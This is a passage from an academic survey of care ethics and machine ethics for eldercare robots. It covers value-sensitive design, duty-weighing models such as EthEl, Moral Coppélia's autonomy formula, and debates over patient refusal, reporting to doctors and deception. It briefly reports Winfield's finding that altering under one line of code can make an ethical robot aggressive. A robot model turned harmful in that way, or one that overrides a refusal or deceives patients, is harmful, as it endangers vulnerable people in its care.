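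Their best evidence concerns Paro, the robot seal. James Wright studied a Japanese nursing home for people with dementia where the residents seemed happy with it. The staff were more ambivalent. They had to supervise the robot constantly and deal with residents' new anxieties, jealousies and excessive attachments, and nobody recognised or supported this extra work. The study covers one home and one robot, but the pattern would carry over to lifting. If a machine frightens the man, a care assistant has to calm him, and a rota that includes the minutes saved on the lift probably won't include the time she spends doing so.

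Liedo and colleagues also discuss the "wee-bot", an imaginary robot that van Wynsberghe designed by her own method. She had noticed that nurses on some wards collected cancer patients' urine samples, which contained toxins, without enough time or equipment to do it safely. The wee-bot would collect the samples and leave the nurse to look after the patient's feelings. Liedo and colleagues agree that this would help, but worry that it would also let the hospital claim to have dealt with its nurses' conditions while leaving the wards understaffed.

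The method can accommodate part of this objection. In step 5, the design team already compares roles and responsibilities, and a careful team would notice the assistant who has to calm the man. Liedo and colleagues themselves say that designers can ask whether a robot makes emotional labour harder or easier. The rest is beyond any design team's control. The team can recommend that two people be present for every lift, but it can't hire them. If the home then sends one person or none, it is using the robot in a practice that the team never assessed when it judged the robot sound.

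### The method in use, 2024–2026

For more than a decade, people cited CCVSD far more than they used it. Vetter, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2024), in *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, knew of no empirical study that had followed it. Other researchers had extended the framework, for instance by adding touch, or mentioned it as related work. One review had used it with Tronto's scheme to analyse qualitative findings from user studies of humanoid robots in residential care, and had drawn design principles from those findings. The reasons it gave for the robots' limited success included extra burdens on care workers and a loss of the workers' autonomy. Vetter and colleagues thought that such principles added another abstract layer and that designers needed to know the particular place they were designing for.

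They tried to supply that knowledge by working with an Austrian non-profit care provider. Researchers accompanied seven care workers for four to eight hours of a working day each, then interviewed six of them, three from a care home and three who visited people at home. They also turned the framework into a set of cards and held three workshops at the care home, each with one care worker and one resident. All ten participants were women, and three were residents.

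From the interviews and workshops they developed five themes about good care:

- trust that builds up through time and routine
- negotiation between the people involved
- emotional care that goes in both directions
- care workers looking after themselves
- the part that objects and materials play in care

They then wrote six short fictional scenes about introducing a robot into the care, without building one, to bring out the tensions it would cause.

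The study supports the first two steps of the method, since it found things a designer could easily miss, such as negotiation and the workers' care for themselves. It also departs from CCVSD in an important way, because Vetter and colleagues gathered values from the participants and set aside the framework's underlying care theory, whose categories might not fit people's experience. That is sensible fieldwork, but it raises Manders-Huits's question again of why designers should serve the values people happen to report. The workshops also left out people with moderate or severe dementia, so nobody like the man in the lift contributed.

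In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Landuyt (2026) applied the method at a robotics company. He thought engineers wanted to build caring robots but lacked the tools to turn care values into technical decisions. His case study was software that steers a wheeled robot, the PAL Tiago, around people with some regard for their personal space.

Landuyt found a problem in each of three phases. He interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups meant different things by the same care values. He responded with a "prospective value hierarchy", a tool that translates a value into technical constraints. While writing the software, he found that van Wynsberghe's steps skip technical development, where engineers make many trade-offs by default, and he added a procedure for recording these as ethical decisions. When 20 people, including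 care receivers, caregivers and managers, compared the results, they judged the same robot behaviour differently depending on the care setting.

The company's engineers said that the tools helped them structure what they already knew. This is encouraging, but it comes from one company, where Landuyt was doing his own project, and the task was steering down a corridor, where a refusal means that someone wants more room. The software also steers by a cost function, a formula that scores possible movements, and Landuyt calls its weights the "Magic Numbers" of ethics in one heading of his thesis. So a care-centred project in a real company still ended up with numerical weights, though Landuyt adds that somebody has to write down who chose them and why.

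His third finding is a problem for any robot sold to many homes. If people judge the same behaviour differently in different settings, a team that has studied one nursing home can't assume that its recommendations hold in another.

Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, offer some evidence on how far caregivers' views differ. They recruited 298 people with healthcare experience through the online platform Prolific, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched one video for each of four kinds of robot, rated the robots, and could also answer open questions about ethics. To sort these answers, the researchers combined van Wynsberghe's care ethics with consequentialism and Nussbaum's capability approach, because they expected care ethics alone to miss some of the participants' concerns.

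The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores are more favourable. The ethical score combines ratings of qualities such as how fair and how morally right the robot's behaviour seemed.

| Robot | Ethical score, US | Ethical score, Mexico and Chile | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers supplies | 6.11 | 6.21 | 5.84 | 6.21 |
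| Helps patients into bed | 5.82 | 6.15 | 5.46 | 6.10 |
| Monitors vital signs | 5.85 | 6.07 | 5.73 | 6.09 |
| Assists with mobility | 6.16 | 6.45 | 6.07 | 6.59 |

Caregivers liked all four robots. Among the Americans, the robot that helps patients into bed scored lowest on both measures, though the gaps were small. Robot type accounted for under 2 per cent of the variation in the ethical scores. In their written answers, participants hoped for lighter workloads, less risk and more autonomy for patients, and worried about dependability, human oversight and jobs. The groups shared many of these concerns but interpreted and ranked them differently.

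The most popular robot in the survey, an exoskeleton that helps patients walk, is distantly related to HAL, but the patient wears it rather than the nurse, so its popularity gives little support to van Wynsberghe's verdict on lifting. The survey's bed robot assists a caregiver, whereas RI-MAN replaces one, so the ratings don't test her doubts about RI-MAN either. None of the open questions mentions a patient who refuses. The people rating the bed robot would also be standing beside the bed, and patients lying in it might rate it differently.

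## Machine ethicists' replies, 2012–2019

Care-centred design can prepare a home for a robot, but it gives little guidance on what the robot should do when it is alone with someone who says no. Machine ethicists kept working on that problem. A few rebuilt their models to incorporate criticisms similar to the care ethicists'. Others defended claims the critics had not disputed, such as the need for more help in care homes.

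### Autonomy in six parts

MedEthEx scores another attempt at persuasion as −1 on autonomy, whether it is an explanation or a sigh. Matthijs Pontier, a researcher at VU University Amsterdam, and the ethicist Guy Widdershoven built a model that can distinguish the two. They objected that people often equate autonomy with freedom from interference, or negative autonomy. In their view, a person also needs positive autonomy, the ability to make a considered choice that fits her plan for her life. They knew the care ethics literature. Pontier and colleagues cite Tronto for the view that care is good only when it is personal, and they thank van Wynsberghe for discussing their drafts.

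Their program, Moral Coppélia, gives each of the four principles a weight, with autonomy highest and justice lowest. For every possible action it multiplies each weight by an estimate of how far the action serves that principle, and adds up the products. This is weighing in the literal sense, unlike the Andersons' list of thresholds. The new part is the estimate for autonomy, in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

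- Autonomy = positive autonomy × negative autonomy
- Positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection
- Negative autonomy = a weighted sum of privacy, mental integrity and physical integrity

The program multiplies the parts of positive autonomy because a clear mind is no use to someone who has no information. It adds the parts of negative autonomy because a person who loses some privacy may still be largely in charge of herself. Before choosing an action, it estimates how each option would change the six variables and calculates how much autonomy the patient would have afterwards.

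The model works well when applied to the woman's tablet with invented numbers. Suppose nobody has told her that she could take the tablet in the evening, so she scores only 0.5 for information, but 0.9 for cognitive functioning and 0.8 for reflection. Privacy and both kinds of integrity start at 1 and have equal weights.

| Response | What changes | Her autonomy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accept her answer | Nothing | 0.36 |
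| Repeat the reminder until she gives in | Mental integrity falls to 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Email the doctor without asking her | Privacy falls to 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Ask what is wrong and explain the evening dose | Information rises to 0.9, mental integrity falls to 0.9 | 0.63 |

This answers much of the relational objection that nobody can fix the autonomy score in advance if the response changes the person's autonomy. The model also distinguishes Ada, who thinks she has taken her tablet, from Beth, who is frightened of it. Ada lacks a fact, so showing her the pill box makes her better informed. Beth has the facts but is too scared to reflect on them, so another reminder would not help her.

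The man with dementia scores much lower. If his information is 0.2 and his cognitive functioning and reflection are both 0.1, his positive autonomy is 0.002. A robot that lifts him while he pushes it away might reduce his physical integrity from 1 to 0, and his autonomy would fall from 0.002 to about 0.001. The same grip on the woman would reduce hers from 0.36 to 0.24. Pontier and colleagues intend something like this, since they hold that a person who cannot deliberate is not autonomous. But respect for autonomy then gives almost no protection to the person who most depends on other people's restraint, so his protection has to come from non-maleficence. A care ethicist would say his stiffening requires a response whatever his autonomy score.

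None of the six variables describes a relationship either. The woman's information rises to 0.9 only if she listens, which depends on who is explaining and how the last conversation went. A designer could lower the estimate for a robot the woman distrusts, but that would only write the designer's own thinking about the relationship into the formula.

Positive autonomy can also become a reason to pressure a patient. Pontier and colleagues say that a patient in rehabilitation may have to give up some freedom for a while to gain a clearer mind later. *Robots That Stimulate Autonomy*, a companion paper, proposes using the model where a robot has to constrain someone's negative autonomy to stimulate the positive kind, for example by steering a patient towards a healthier choice. The distinction comes from Isaiah Berlin's two concepts of liberty, and Berlin worried that positive liberty lets people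 coerce others in the name of what those others would want if they were wiser. As a partial safeguard, Pontier and colleagues insist that reflection can lead people to accept health risks for the sake of other values, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. So a woman who has thought about the risk of a stroke and prefers to take it should score high on autonomy, and the robot should leave her alone.

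### What the matching verdicts show

In six simulations of real medical cases, Moral Coppélia's conclusions matched those of expert ethicists. The team then applied the twofold model of autonomy to cases from Dutch medical courts, and the results matched the judges' rulings. In some of those cases, long-term positive autonomy outweighed short-term self-determination, which seemed to justify coercion.

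Agreement with ethicists' verdicts tests a machine's arithmetic only after somebody has estimated how far each action serves each principle. It doesn't test whether a machine beside the woman's chair could make those estimates, or show that one kind of arithmetic is better than another. In the collection by van Rysewyk and Pontier, Gary Comstock and Joshua Lucas took the medical case that the Andersons had used and reached the same verdict with a version of act utilitarianism, the theory that the Andersons had abandoned. Because a theory with no duties in it can reproduce the verdict, agreement with ethicists is weak evidence that a robot is weighing the right things.

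Pontier and colleagues also took up a criticism that principlists concentrate on rational argument and neglect interpretation and communication. This closely resembles the complaint that a duty-weighing robot starts weighing before anyone has understood the refusal. They responded by adding the emotions of the agent making the decision. The full system scores an action by a weighted sum of its morality, its usefulness for the agent's own goals, and the agent's expected emotional state afterward.

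The model has some merit as a description of human decisions. It can explain why most people would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. In another study, 153 participants estimated how likely they were to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. After the researchers tuned the model on half the sample, it predicted the other half's answers better than versions with only moral, rational or emotional factors. But the reply doesn't address the criticism, which was about understanding the woman, and she gains nothing if a robot's choice depends partly on its own simulated mood.

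### Care as movement

Much of the care ethics case applies to any machine, because it holds that a machine cannot feel concern. In *Care is in the Air*, Meacham and Studley reply that even a robot with no inner life could, in principle, help to create what they call an environment of care.

Some machine ethicists argue that hidden feelings can't be what makes a relationship a caring one, because people have no access to one another's inner states. A patient sees a nurse's face and hands but never her feelings, yet the two can have a caring relationship, and people manage something similar with animals. They conclude that a machine that moves in the right ways should not be ruled out as a carer for lacking feelings. They cite a passage from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty about an angry man, whose anger is present in his shouting and gestures rather than hidden in his mind. On their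 view, care too lies in what happens between people.

The fact that nobody can see a carer's feelings probably doesn't mean that they don't matter. People can't see into a bank's vault either, but they rely on the money being there and would behave very differently if they learned that it was empty. Meacham and Studley reply that human carers often pretend. Nurses suppress their own feelings and use a soothing voice to calm a frightened child, and patients still get care. Meacham and Studley also deny that the patient is deceived, arguing that the emotions and relations in the room are real even if the robot is unaware of them. They acknowledge evidence against their view from some brain-imaging studies, which suggest that people respond to artificial emotion much as they do to human emotion, though more weakly, while the regions thought to be involved in inferring another person's thoughts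 stay quiet when the partner is a machine.

Their minimum condition for care suits refusal well. It requires movements that show attentiveness and respond appropriately to signs of vulnerability, and movements that give people reason to expect more of the same. If a lifting robot slowed as soon as the man stiffened, lowered him back to the mattress, and waited with its arms open and still, it would meet this condition better than a nurse looking at a remote control. Anyone who accepts the argument can answer the claim that a robot can't be moved by distress, because what matters is whether it responds. But the argument doesn't support the duty-weighing robot in particular, because a robot can slow down when someone stiffens using good sensors and a well-chosen reflex, without scoring any duties.

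Meacham and Studley find their hypothesis compatible with three of Tronto's four elements: attentiveness, competence and responsiveness. The fourth, responsibility, is harder to reconcile with it. They suggest that a responsible agent may have to be open to sanction, which seems to require that it care about its own continued existence, and perhaps only living things do. They consider saying that a robot is responsible if it behaves responsibly, but doubt that this is what most people mean by the word. Failing that, they would drop responsibility from the list, on the grounds that a robot predictable enough for people to count on already meets the ethical need that responsibility was supposed to meet.

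Predictability is not enough to make a robot responsible in Tronto's sense, at least when a patient refuses. For Tronto, responsibility means taking on a need that nobody has assigned. A robot might offer the tablet at eight every day without fail and still leave the woman with no one who takes it on themselves to ask why she has stopped wanting it. Their claim that a robot can take part in an environment of care offers a better reply, since such an environment can include a nurse who remains responsible, as she does when she wears the HAL suit. Johan Hoorn, who worked with Pontier, took a different approach in the van Rysewyk and Pontier collection. He asked whether a robot should obey every command from a patient with advanced dementia, and offered a seven-step self-test of responsibility for humans and machines. The test begins with merely doing something and ends with whether one's higher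 functions controlled the lower ones.

### A demand for reasons

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) asked why anybody should build artificial moral agents. They meant robots that reason morally about a situation without a human's input at that moment, and about more than safety. They reviewed machine ethicists' arguments that such robots are inevitable and would prevent harm, win public trust, prevent immoral use, reason better than people, and teach people about morality, and found none of them convincing.

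Their most useful point for the care dispute is the distinction between being in a morally charged situation and being given a moral role. A therapy dog in a nursing home is surrounded by vulnerable people, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, uses a caller's speech and breathing to estimate whether he may be having a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the human operator still decides. So the fact that robots are spreading through hospitals and homes doesn't show that they will have to make moral decisions there.

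Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins point out that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding guards or restricting their use. Lawnmowers have covers, and chainsaws are kept out of day-care centres. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, the product should be called a safe robot. Calling it moral invites people to believe that it cares about them, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe the word with a borrowed phrase, "trojan horse". They also ask what standard anyone would use to judge that a machine reasons better, and warn that people who hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. They conclude that the burden of proof lies with the machine ethicists, and propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

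None of this depends on care ethics, and a Kantian could accept most of it. But the distinction between situation and role applies to the woman's case. The robot enters a morally charged situation when it brings her the tablet, and it takes on a moral role when it decides whether to tell her doctor that she refused. A robot modelled on Corti would tell a person what she said and leave that decision to them.

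### Right behaviour without feeling

In their joint answer, Poulsen and colleagues addressed the reasons one at a time, each writing separately. They agreed that the research was worthwhile but agreed on little else.

The Andersons say they never claimed that all such machines were inevitable, only that machines whose actions matter ethically are already being developed and need ethical principles. They also reject reducing ethics to safety, because an ethical agent should take the best available action, which may involve some harm. For example, a robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to keep him from running in front of a car.

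The Andersons argue that an ethical robot should have no feelings, because feelings are not needed for behaving well and can get in the way when people are carried away by them. But they say the robot must recognise the feelings of the people around it and deal with them properly, and they think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot feels something for them. This fairly answers critics who object that the machine is cold, but not the complaint that the robot doesn't know what the refusal is about. The Andersons' own condition makes that complaint more pressing, because dealing properly with the woman's feelings means noticing that she is embarrassed about her visitors and not frightened of the drug, and none of EthEl's five inputs captures this.

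The Andersons' handling of another example has the same strength and weakness. To show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do, van Wynsberghe and Robbins had imagined an older man asking a robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons see a plain conflict between the duty to respect his autonomy and the duty to prevent harm. If his doctor has asked the robot to contact her when he drinks heavily, because he may be getting depressed or because the wine would react with his medication, the robot should contact her and not bring the glass. They rightly treat the request as a possible sign of something else. But the doctor identified that possibility beforehand, and no one in the room asks him how his evening is going.

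The Andersons also appeal to the shortage of carers. They say an older person at home is better off with an ethical robot than with nobody, which is probably true. But the shortage doesn't justify preferring a robot that weighs duties over other machines that would help, such as an exoskeleton or a pill dispenser that phones the person's daughter. Care ethicists would add that the shortage is partly a political choice about what to pay for.

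The two camps are closer on human involvement than their tone suggests. The Andersons again want a human involved where ethicists disagree. If care ethicists are right that many refusals have no agreed answer until someone has talked to the person, this requirement covers many of them.

### Whether automating the task hands over the role

Fabio Fossa, a philosopher at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, gives the best reply to the distinction between situation and role. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role, even if nobody intended it. Corti is not a counterexample, because it only supports an operator. If someone had automated the entire emergency service, the question of whether the machine had a moral role would arise again.

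Designers could make the machine freeze whenever a moral question arises, but Fossa thinks this would defeat the purpose of automating the task. In care, freezing may also be dangerous, for example if it leaves a man hanging between his bed and his chair. Fossa also imagines a patient, a hundred years from now, whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. A robot feeds her safely. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her. This is safe but morally wrong, so safety can't be the whole specification. Of the examples in the exchange, this is the closest to the declined tablet.

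Fossa's case proves that designers must plan for refusal, but not that the robot must reason about it, because a rule that says "stop when she says stop" would have spared her. His conditional also leaves room to divide the task. An engineer can automate carrying a tablet across a room, which needs no moral agency, and route any refusal to a person, since hearing a refusal does need it. Fossa doesn't want machines to pass for moral agents of the human kind. He prefers to think of them as tools that work within constraints people care about, with the morality lying "entirely in our eyes and hands".

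The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thinks machines will need autonomous moral reasoning once they can learn about any domain of facts and move freely among people. A care robot of the kind that engineers could build in 2019 could be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, following rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". But he makes an exception for robots meant to make a patient feel cared for in a sense close to love or friendship. Such a robot would have to mimic emotions and adjust them to many situations. That might take moral reasoning in a limited domain, to find a compromise between the aims of treatment and the patient's feelings. A patient's refusal calls for that compromise, so Rosas concedes more to the care ethicists than his simple rules suggest. He also thinks a robot that mimics feeling does not deceive, provided it follows ethical principles, which puts him at odds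 with the Andersons.

Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, worries that a machine with only safety rules may do nothing in a situation its designers never considered, when some capacity for moral reasoning might have produced a helpful response.

### Poulsen's robot that adjusts to the person

Poulsen accepts more of the care ethicists' position than the other machine ethicists do. He agrees that a particular carer and patient work out good care in practice, and infers that designers can't settle all of a care robot's value trade-offs in advance. Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, therefore use van Wynsberghe's method to design the robot, then let it reorder some values during use to suit the individual.

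The robot's freedom is limited because the values Poulsen calls intrinsic, such as wellbeing, are built in, and only extrinsic ones, such as pleasure, vary with the person's preferences. Safety always comes first. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair has sensors that stop it before it hits anything. It can hand the controls to an impatient user who wants more independence, but if she is about to run into someone, it takes back control. He would not give a surgical robot this kind of discretion, because an ethical decision that disrupted its core task could injure the patient.

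Poulsen tested the approach in a study with 102 participants and concluded that a robot that adapts to each user's values is acceptable, usable and sensitive to those values. Poulsen and Burmeister also report that end users were willing to trust AI decisions they knew about, but not unknown ones. They suggest that the framework is competent at determining good, customised care, but the findings don't show this. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had pointed out that public acceptance of phone tracking doesn't make it acceptable, and people can likewise approve of a robot that gives poor care. Showing competence would require comparing the robot's choices for particular people with what those people, and carers who knew them well, thought right, including on the days when they refused. The result on trust is also a problem for the design, since a robot that decides more in the moment makes more decisions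 that its user could not have known about.

How much this would help the woman depends on which values are at stake in her refusal. If taking the tablet counts as wellbeing and a steady afternoon with her visitors counts as pleasure, the robot may adapt its manner and timing but not accept her refusal. If Poulsen's own limit is applied strictly, the robot might not be allowed to make the decision at all, because bringing the medicine is its core task and a missed dose could harm her.

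Poulsen says that under his scheme it is as if the person were programming the robot herself, within safety limits. This resembles Mol's logic of choice. Under Mol's logic of care, by contrast, the person and her nurse would find out together what suits her. A robot that tracked her changing preferences would respond to her more than EthEl did, which meets the objection that weighing ignores the individual. She would have more control over her care, but she would have nobody to work it out with.

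Poulsen is less convincing on the loss of moral skill. He compares the worry to Socrates' fear that writing would destroy memory, and says that people will go on dealing with each other morally whatever machines do. Erica Neely, a philosopher at Ohio Northern University, similarly remarks that owning a calculator hasn't stopped her doing arithmetic. These replies answer the fear that people in general will forget how to be good, but Vallor's concern was narrower. The daughter's other moral conversations that week would not make up for the refusals she no longer hears.

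### Whose robot it is

Neely's main contribution is to ask what a particular robot is for. A robot meant to extend its owner's reach should bring the fourth glass of wine, just as a grabbing stick picks up whatever its user points it at. A robot whose job is to look after someone's health should probably refuse if the person agreed to have it on those terms, and so consented in advance to some paternalism. She qualifies this heavily, because patients have a right to refuse treatment or withdraw from it, and in palliative care the comfort of the wine may matter more than its effect on the liver. She thinks care is complicated enough that such a robot might well need to weigh these things itself.

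Neely's question is about a relationship, though she doesn't put it that way. The woman may think of the robot as hers, but her doctor chooses its settings. If she agreed last year that it could report missed doses, an email at eleven o'clock is a nuisance she accepted, but if her son had the robot installed, the email is closer to informing on her. A score for the action alone doesn't capture this difference.

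Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, makes the most modest claims for machine ethics. He builds ethical machines to find out whether moral behaviour can be modelled at all, and he is sceptical about using them in the world. In 2019 he thought the call for a moratorium was premature because he knew of only a handful of laboratory prototypes. His group had shown that changing less than one line of code could turn an ethical robot into an aggressive one. The danger is greater if the code for the robot's ethics is confined to a few lines that a hacker can find.

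Winfield also doubts that moral reasoning would make people trust a robot. He would rather have one that can explain itself, so that an older person could ask "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" and get a plain answer. On the figures used earlier, EthEl's answer about the stroke tablet would be that it will email her doctor three hours later. If she heard that on the day the robot arrived, she could object before she had refused any medicine.

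## Proposals that join principles to care ethics, 2020–2026

Since 2020, several writers have sought to draw on both care ethics and machine ethics when choosing the rules an eldercare robot should follow. Most of them share the care ethicists' doubts about a single formula for every patient, and the machine ethicists' belief that a robot alone with someone needs principles of some kind.

### Tronto's elements as principles

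The legal scholar Chan (2020), in *Trust in and Ethical Design of Carebots*, proposes care ethics as the central framework for designing care robots, with principlism as its complement. He finds the usual moral theories hard to program and the official guidelines on robots too general. Tronto's four elements, in his view, are concrete enough for designers and agree with what principlists already believe. He connects them as follows:

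| Tronto's element | What Chan connects it with |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Respect for the patient's autonomy, including her privacy and informed consent |
| Responsibility | Beneficence, and acting as one's professional role requires |
| Competence | Skill and efficiency, as a form of Aristotelian excellence |
| Responsiveness | Reciprocity, which utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists also value |

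Some useful advice follows from this. A robot should announce itself when it enters a private room, for example, and staff should switch off its video during intimate care. But a principlist could have reached the same advice from old rules about privacy.

The refused tablet is a harder case. Chan concedes that respecting a patient's autonomy can conflict with her other needs, and says that the designer must strike a "judicious balance" between her freedom to decide and her health, but he doesn't say how to find it. He describes the Andersons' time-based formula as one way to strike such a balance and raises no objection to it, so a robot that met his standard could behave exactly like EthEl. Pairing attentiveness with autonomy also leaves out much of what Tronto meant by attentiveness, such as noticing that the woman needs to be steady on her feet. So in the robot's decision, the care terms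 are mostly new names for the duties.

Chan wants robots to assist nurses, not replace them, with a nurse supervising so that a patient's refusal would reach someone who could ask about it. He would allow a vulnerable person to be deceived only if the developer means well by the patient, the patient really benefits, no workable alternative exists, and the deception doesn't infringe the patient's autonomy more than other means would. His example is Simulated Presence, a recording of a relative's side of a telephone call, which a person with Alzheimer's disease may take for a new conversation every time.

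A care home could use something similar to calm the man in the lift, by playing his daughter's voice as the robot's arms slide under him. Under Chan's conditions, the home would first have to ask whether the daughter, or an assistant who knows him, could be in the room. A care ethicist could accept that rule, and a manager short of staff would find it inconvenient, which suggests that it would constrain what care homes do.

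### Two principles that nobody ranks

Chan keeps the principles of medical ethics as they are, but Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (2021), want to rework them. They call the approach that van Wynsberghe takes from Tronto "non-principled", and think a robot needs principles because it has no character to guide it. The label is a little unfair, since Tronto accepts principles. Van Wynsberghe also wrote her method for design teams, while Pirni and colleagues treat it as a way of programming machines.

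Pirni and colleagues add two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. They define autonomy as pursuing one's own aims while taking care of other people's ability to pursue theirs. Vulnerability is the condition of depending on others to survive and to get anything done, so it applies to nurses as well as patients. They call both principles "orientative", a term they take from Kant's account of ideas that can guide reason but can never be fully reached.

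Pirni and colleagues recognize that principles can conflict. A robot ordered to protect patients might stop a surgeon who is about to operate, or report a patient's wish to die when she wanted it kept private. They argue that adding a higher principle to settle such conflicts will probably produce new ones. They instead treat autonomy and vulnerability as complementary and give neither priority, even in an extreme conflict. This removes the ranking but does not resolve the conflict. The woman exercises her autonomy by declining the tablet, and she is vulnerable both to a stroke and to a fall. A robot that must give equal priority to her autonomy and her vulnerability still has to act at nine o'clock. Pirni and colleagues leave the translation into design requirements to later work.

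In practice the robot's choice would depend on another part of their proposal, which they call "synthetic sensitivity". They say a robot can't sympathise with anyone, but it can register approval and disapproval, and treat approval as a reason to repeat what it did and disapproval as a reason to change. Here the care element makes a difference, because the woman's reaction changes what the robot does next. If she frowns whenever it stands over her, it might learn to leave the tablet on the table and go away.

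Approval is a poor measure of whether care has met a need, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pressing the woman earns the robot −1 from her and +1 from her daughter, who is relieved to see the pill box empty, and that leaving her alone earns the reverse. Both actions then total 0, and the robot's behaviour would depend on whose face its camera saw more often. If the robot counted only the woman's reactions, it could learn to stop bringing a tablet she dislikes, because her reaction this morning would not reflect a stroke next year. It would also learn that its lifting is fine from a care-home resident who has given up objecting. Tronto asked carers to stay alert to abuse when they interpret a person's response, and a tally of approval does not include that check. Her followers would probably support the aim but reject approval as the measure.

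### The people behind the robot

Whose approval counts depends partly on who else is involved. Li (2022) takes this up in a chapter, written with van Wynsberghe, of the Delft doctoral thesis *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*. Li and van Wynsberghe place the robot between the patient and a system of doctors, nurses, relatives and managers, whereas researchers on human–robot interaction usually picture a person and a machine.

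They describe three levels of complexity. At the simplest, clinicians supply the knowledge in a chatbot and the patient talks to it. At the second, the exchange with the machine also leads to direct contact between patient and carer, as when a monitoring robot raises an alarm and a nurse or relative gets in touch. At the most complex, information moves in every direction, as when a distant specialist examines a patient through a robot with a camera while staff at the bedside carry out the tests. EthEl fits the second level. On this model, the email to the doctor is only one part of the exchange, and a designer would also have to ask whether the doctor rings the woman and what he says.

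The model also makes it less clear whom she is refusing. The robot acts for the health service, but it usually stays connected to the company that built it, which may store and use the data it collects. She might trust her doctor completely but dislike the company, which may receive the record of her refusal. Li worries about lost detail too. A paediatrician who suspects that a child is being abused can look further, whereas a machine passes on what its makers built it to collect, so a record such as "Declined, 08:00" loses detail about her refusal.

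Li discusses a case in which a hospital has chosen the Japanese lifting robot ROBEAR for efficiency and a nurse has to use it, but the patient refuses to be lifted by it. Li holds that staff need the freedom to handle this as they see fit, and that they should help design and evaluate the machines. The important decision then belongs to whoever bought the robot and wrote the rules for using it. A caregiver in a nursing home in Suzhou, China, told Li about a toileting robot that a company had brought for a trial. Residents had to lie still in one position, and the machine rubbed their skin. The staff ended up doing the job themselves.

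Li objects to treating autonomy as all or nothing, so that a competent person decides alone and anyone else has a proxy decide for her. Many older people want to decide with others. Some patients choose to die in hospital mainly to spare their families, whatever they would have preferred for themselves. In Li's exploratory study in Suzhou, interviewees valued relationships more than independence. Drawing on Confucian thought and care ethics, Li asks designers to build for this relational kind of autonomy. They might otherwise miss, for example, that when KOMPAÏ, a robot with a walking frame, lets a person with weak legs walk without a caregiver, it also takes away a chance to talk to one.

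If the woman refuses the tablet after an informed discussion, Li would respect her decision. If she hasn't had that discussion, a designer who follows Li would arrange one, perhaps with her daughter. This does more than rename an input, because it changes why anyone is told. The daughter is told about the tablet so that she can help her mother think it over, rather than check on her.

Family consultation has its own dangers. An outsider can't easily tell whether a mother is giving way out of love or because she is tired of arguing, and a robot that automatically calls her daughter does so without asking whether the mother wants her to know. Still, a care ethicist could accept most of Li's account because it leaves the decision to people. For the same reason, it is less useful to an engineer deciding what a robot should do when nobody answers the phone.

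### A robot that stands in for its user

That house is where the philosopher Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, begins. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. The best moral reason for care robots is that they could increase people's autonomy by letting them stay in their own homes.
2. They can do so only if no human carer has to supervise them all the time.
3. An unsupervised robot will meet morally relevant situations, so it needs some ability to make moral decisions.
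4. Since the purpose is the user's autonomy, those decisions should follow her values and not those of a panel of experts.

The last step is aimed at the Andersons. Misselhorn scores a patient who understands the consequences and refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, where the likely complications are not too serious:

| Response | Autonomy | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
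| Keep trying to persuade | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Under the rule that MedEthEx learned, the nurse should accept, because accepting leads by 3 on autonomy. But Misselhorn also sets out a later version of the Andersons' principle, under which an action is preferable if it leads by at least 1 on harm or at least 3 on benefit, regardless of autonomy. A third clause sets limits on all three duties. Persuading leads by 2 on harm, so persuading the same patient is preferable under the later version.

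She doesn't make this comparison, but it supports her argument. The change of rule also affects the woman who prefers the risk of a stroke to a dizzy afternoon. Under the earlier rule, the robot would not report a fully autonomous refusal. Under the later one, with the same figures as before, it would email her doctor at eleven o'clock however settled her choice was. The Andersons developed the later rule for reminders, and may not have had such refusals in mind.

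Misselhorn finds three duties too coarse because they combine physical health with psychological wellbeing and don't clearly cover dignity, privacy or enjoyment. She also doubts that anyone has the expertise to settle these matters for other people. Following Rawls, she points out that careful people can weigh the same evidence differently, so when a decision mainly affects one person, that person has a special claim to do the weighing. The Andersons have since tried to include public opinion by crowd-sourcing data, but she regards this as paternalism by the majority as well as by experts.

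Her alternative is a "moral avatar", a robot that represents or extends its user's moral character. Its designers would start with values from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, a theory of what people need to flourish, and interview people who need care to find out what those values mean to them. The user would then work through scenarios in which the values conflict, deciding, for example, whether the robot should step in if she hasn't moved for a while, or whether it should monitor her health and report to a hospital. The robot would infer from her answers how she ranks the values, apply the ranking to new cases, and keep revising it as she comments on what the robot does. She could override the robot at any time.

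Misselhorn gives no formula for the inference, but an invented example shows how it might work. The robot rates the danger of a missed dose from 0 to 4. In the scenarios, the woman says the robot may not tell her doctor when the danger is 1 but may when it is 3. Missing her stroke tablet rates 2, so her answers don't cover it. Another scenario would narrow the gap, as would asking her that morning, since she is present.

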